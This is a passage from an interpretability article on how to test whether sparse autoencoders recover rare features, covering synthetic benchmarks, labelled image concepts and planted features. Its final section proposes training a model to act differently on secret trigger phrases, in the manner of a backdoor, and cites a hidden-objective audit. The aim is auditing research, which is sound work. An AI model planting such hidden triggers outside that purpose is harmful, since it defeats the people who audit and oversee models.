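
Synthetic data are much better suited to finding out why an SAE fails. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the space containing the benchmark's features from 1,536 dimensions down to 256, the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. It was using the overlap between features to reconstruct activations with the wrong latents. On a language model, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction. They also couldn't have increased the overlap while keeping the features the same.

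Researchers can also change one property of synthetic data at a time. Real text with more topics has more features, a different distribution of frequencies and different correlations, so researchers can't tell which of these makes an SAE worse. Choi and colleagues used this control to show that, for TopK, a longer tail hurts recovery with 3,072 features but slightly helps it with 12,288. A study of real text would probably have missed this reversal.

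The results also help evaluate measures researchers can use on real models. Across all of Choi and colleagues' methods and synthetic settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and the correlation for coefficients was 0.99. This supports using agreement as a rough guide when the true features are unknown. But both figures compare averages over whole dictionaries, so they don't show that agreement on a particular rare latent means the latent is right. Song and colleagues found that the link also weakens when an SAE has more latents than there are features.

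A theory can be tested on real models even without a list of their features. Peng and colleagues assumed that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions and derived how an SAE should change as it gets wider. For example, a general feature that disappears when a latent splits should return in a still wider SAE, alongside the more specific features.

They checked this on two embedding models with three hierarchies of concepts: word prefixes, places and species. Recovery at every level of the hierarchies was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, the two largest widths they tried. In some cases, recovery of the general concept first got worse as the SAE grew and then improved again. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five wider SAEs.

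These results suggest that an SAE can learn rare specific concepts without permanently losing the general ones. They are better evidence about real models than a high score on synthetic data, because the theory could have failed the test. But they don't show how wide an SAE has to be to learn a concept of a given rarity.

### Concepts that people have labelled

Another way to get known answers from a real model is to use data in which people have already labelled the concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. It uses bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as wing colour, and photographs of everyday scenes labelled for the objects in them.

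For each concept, Klotz and colleagues looked for up to three latents that together fire on the right images, because a concept can be split across latents. If one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies, neither alone is a good detector of a striped belly. The method picks the best latent first, then the one that best covers the images still missed, and stops when another latent no longer improves F1. It also subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same width, because wider SAEs have more latents to choose from and so get better scores by chance.

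A latent that fires on the right images might still be responding to something else, such as the background. To check this, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, and removed the pairs in which the edit had failed. They then measured how the matched latents changed:

score = (average change in latents for the added attribute) − (average change in latents for the removed attribute)

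For example, suppose researchers change a bird's breast from plain to spotted in 100 pictures. The latents for "spotted" switch on in 60 pictures and off in 5, an average change of 0.55. The latents for "plain" switch off in 50 and on in 10, an average change of −0.40. The score is 0.95 out of a maximum of 2.

The two tests often disagreed for wide SAEs. On the everyday scenes, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew and then levelled off, but for three of the four SAE designs, the response to the edits got worse in the widest dictionaries. Using the labels alone would have overstated how well the wide SAEs worked. The SAEs also matched the labels much less well than linear probes did.

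Chance matches are an even bigger risk for rare concepts, because there are few positive examples to rule them out. Labelling also becomes impractical, because people would have to look through about 100 million pictures to find 100 examples of a concept that occurs in one picture in a million.

Edited pairs avoid this problem because researchers can make as many test examples of a rare concept as they need without adding any to the SAE's training data. The rewritten queries in *Safe-SAIL* apply a similar idea to text. If researchers also estimated how often each concept occurs in the training data, they could use such pairs to measure how recovery changes with frequency in a real model. The results would still cover only concepts that people thought to label or edit.

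### Planting a rare feature in a real model

Researchers could add a known feature to a real model's activations. They would choose a direction and a strength, add that vector to one in a million of the SAE's training activations, chosen at random, and check whether the SAE learns it. Everything else in the activations would be real, including the curved features and correlations that synthetic data leave out. By repeating this at several frequencies and strengths, they could measure how many examples an SAE needs. But the added vector has no connection to the text, so it could be easier or harder to learn than one of the model's own features.

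A more realistic version would be to train the model to behave differently when it reads a secret phrase. Researchers already plant behaviours in models to test auditing methods, as Marks and colleagues did in their hidden-objective audit. In a billion tokens of SAE training data, one phrase could appear a million times, another 10,000 times and a third 100 times. Each phrase would trigger a similar behaviour, so differences in recovery would mostly be due to frequency.

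The same experiment could separate rarity in the model's training data from rarity in the SAE's, which are hard to tell apart in Claude. Some phrases would be common in the model's data and rare in the SAE's, and others the reverse. If the SAE missed only the phrases that were rare in its own data, adding text about a danger to that data should be an effective remedy. If it also missed phrases that were common in its own data but rare in the model's, it would be more likely that the model represents those phrases too weakly for the SAE to find.

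To plant a trigger, researchers have to train the model on enough examples for the behaviour to work reliably, which might produce an unusually strong and distinct feature. An SAE that found that feature could still miss a weaker one that the model had developed by itself.
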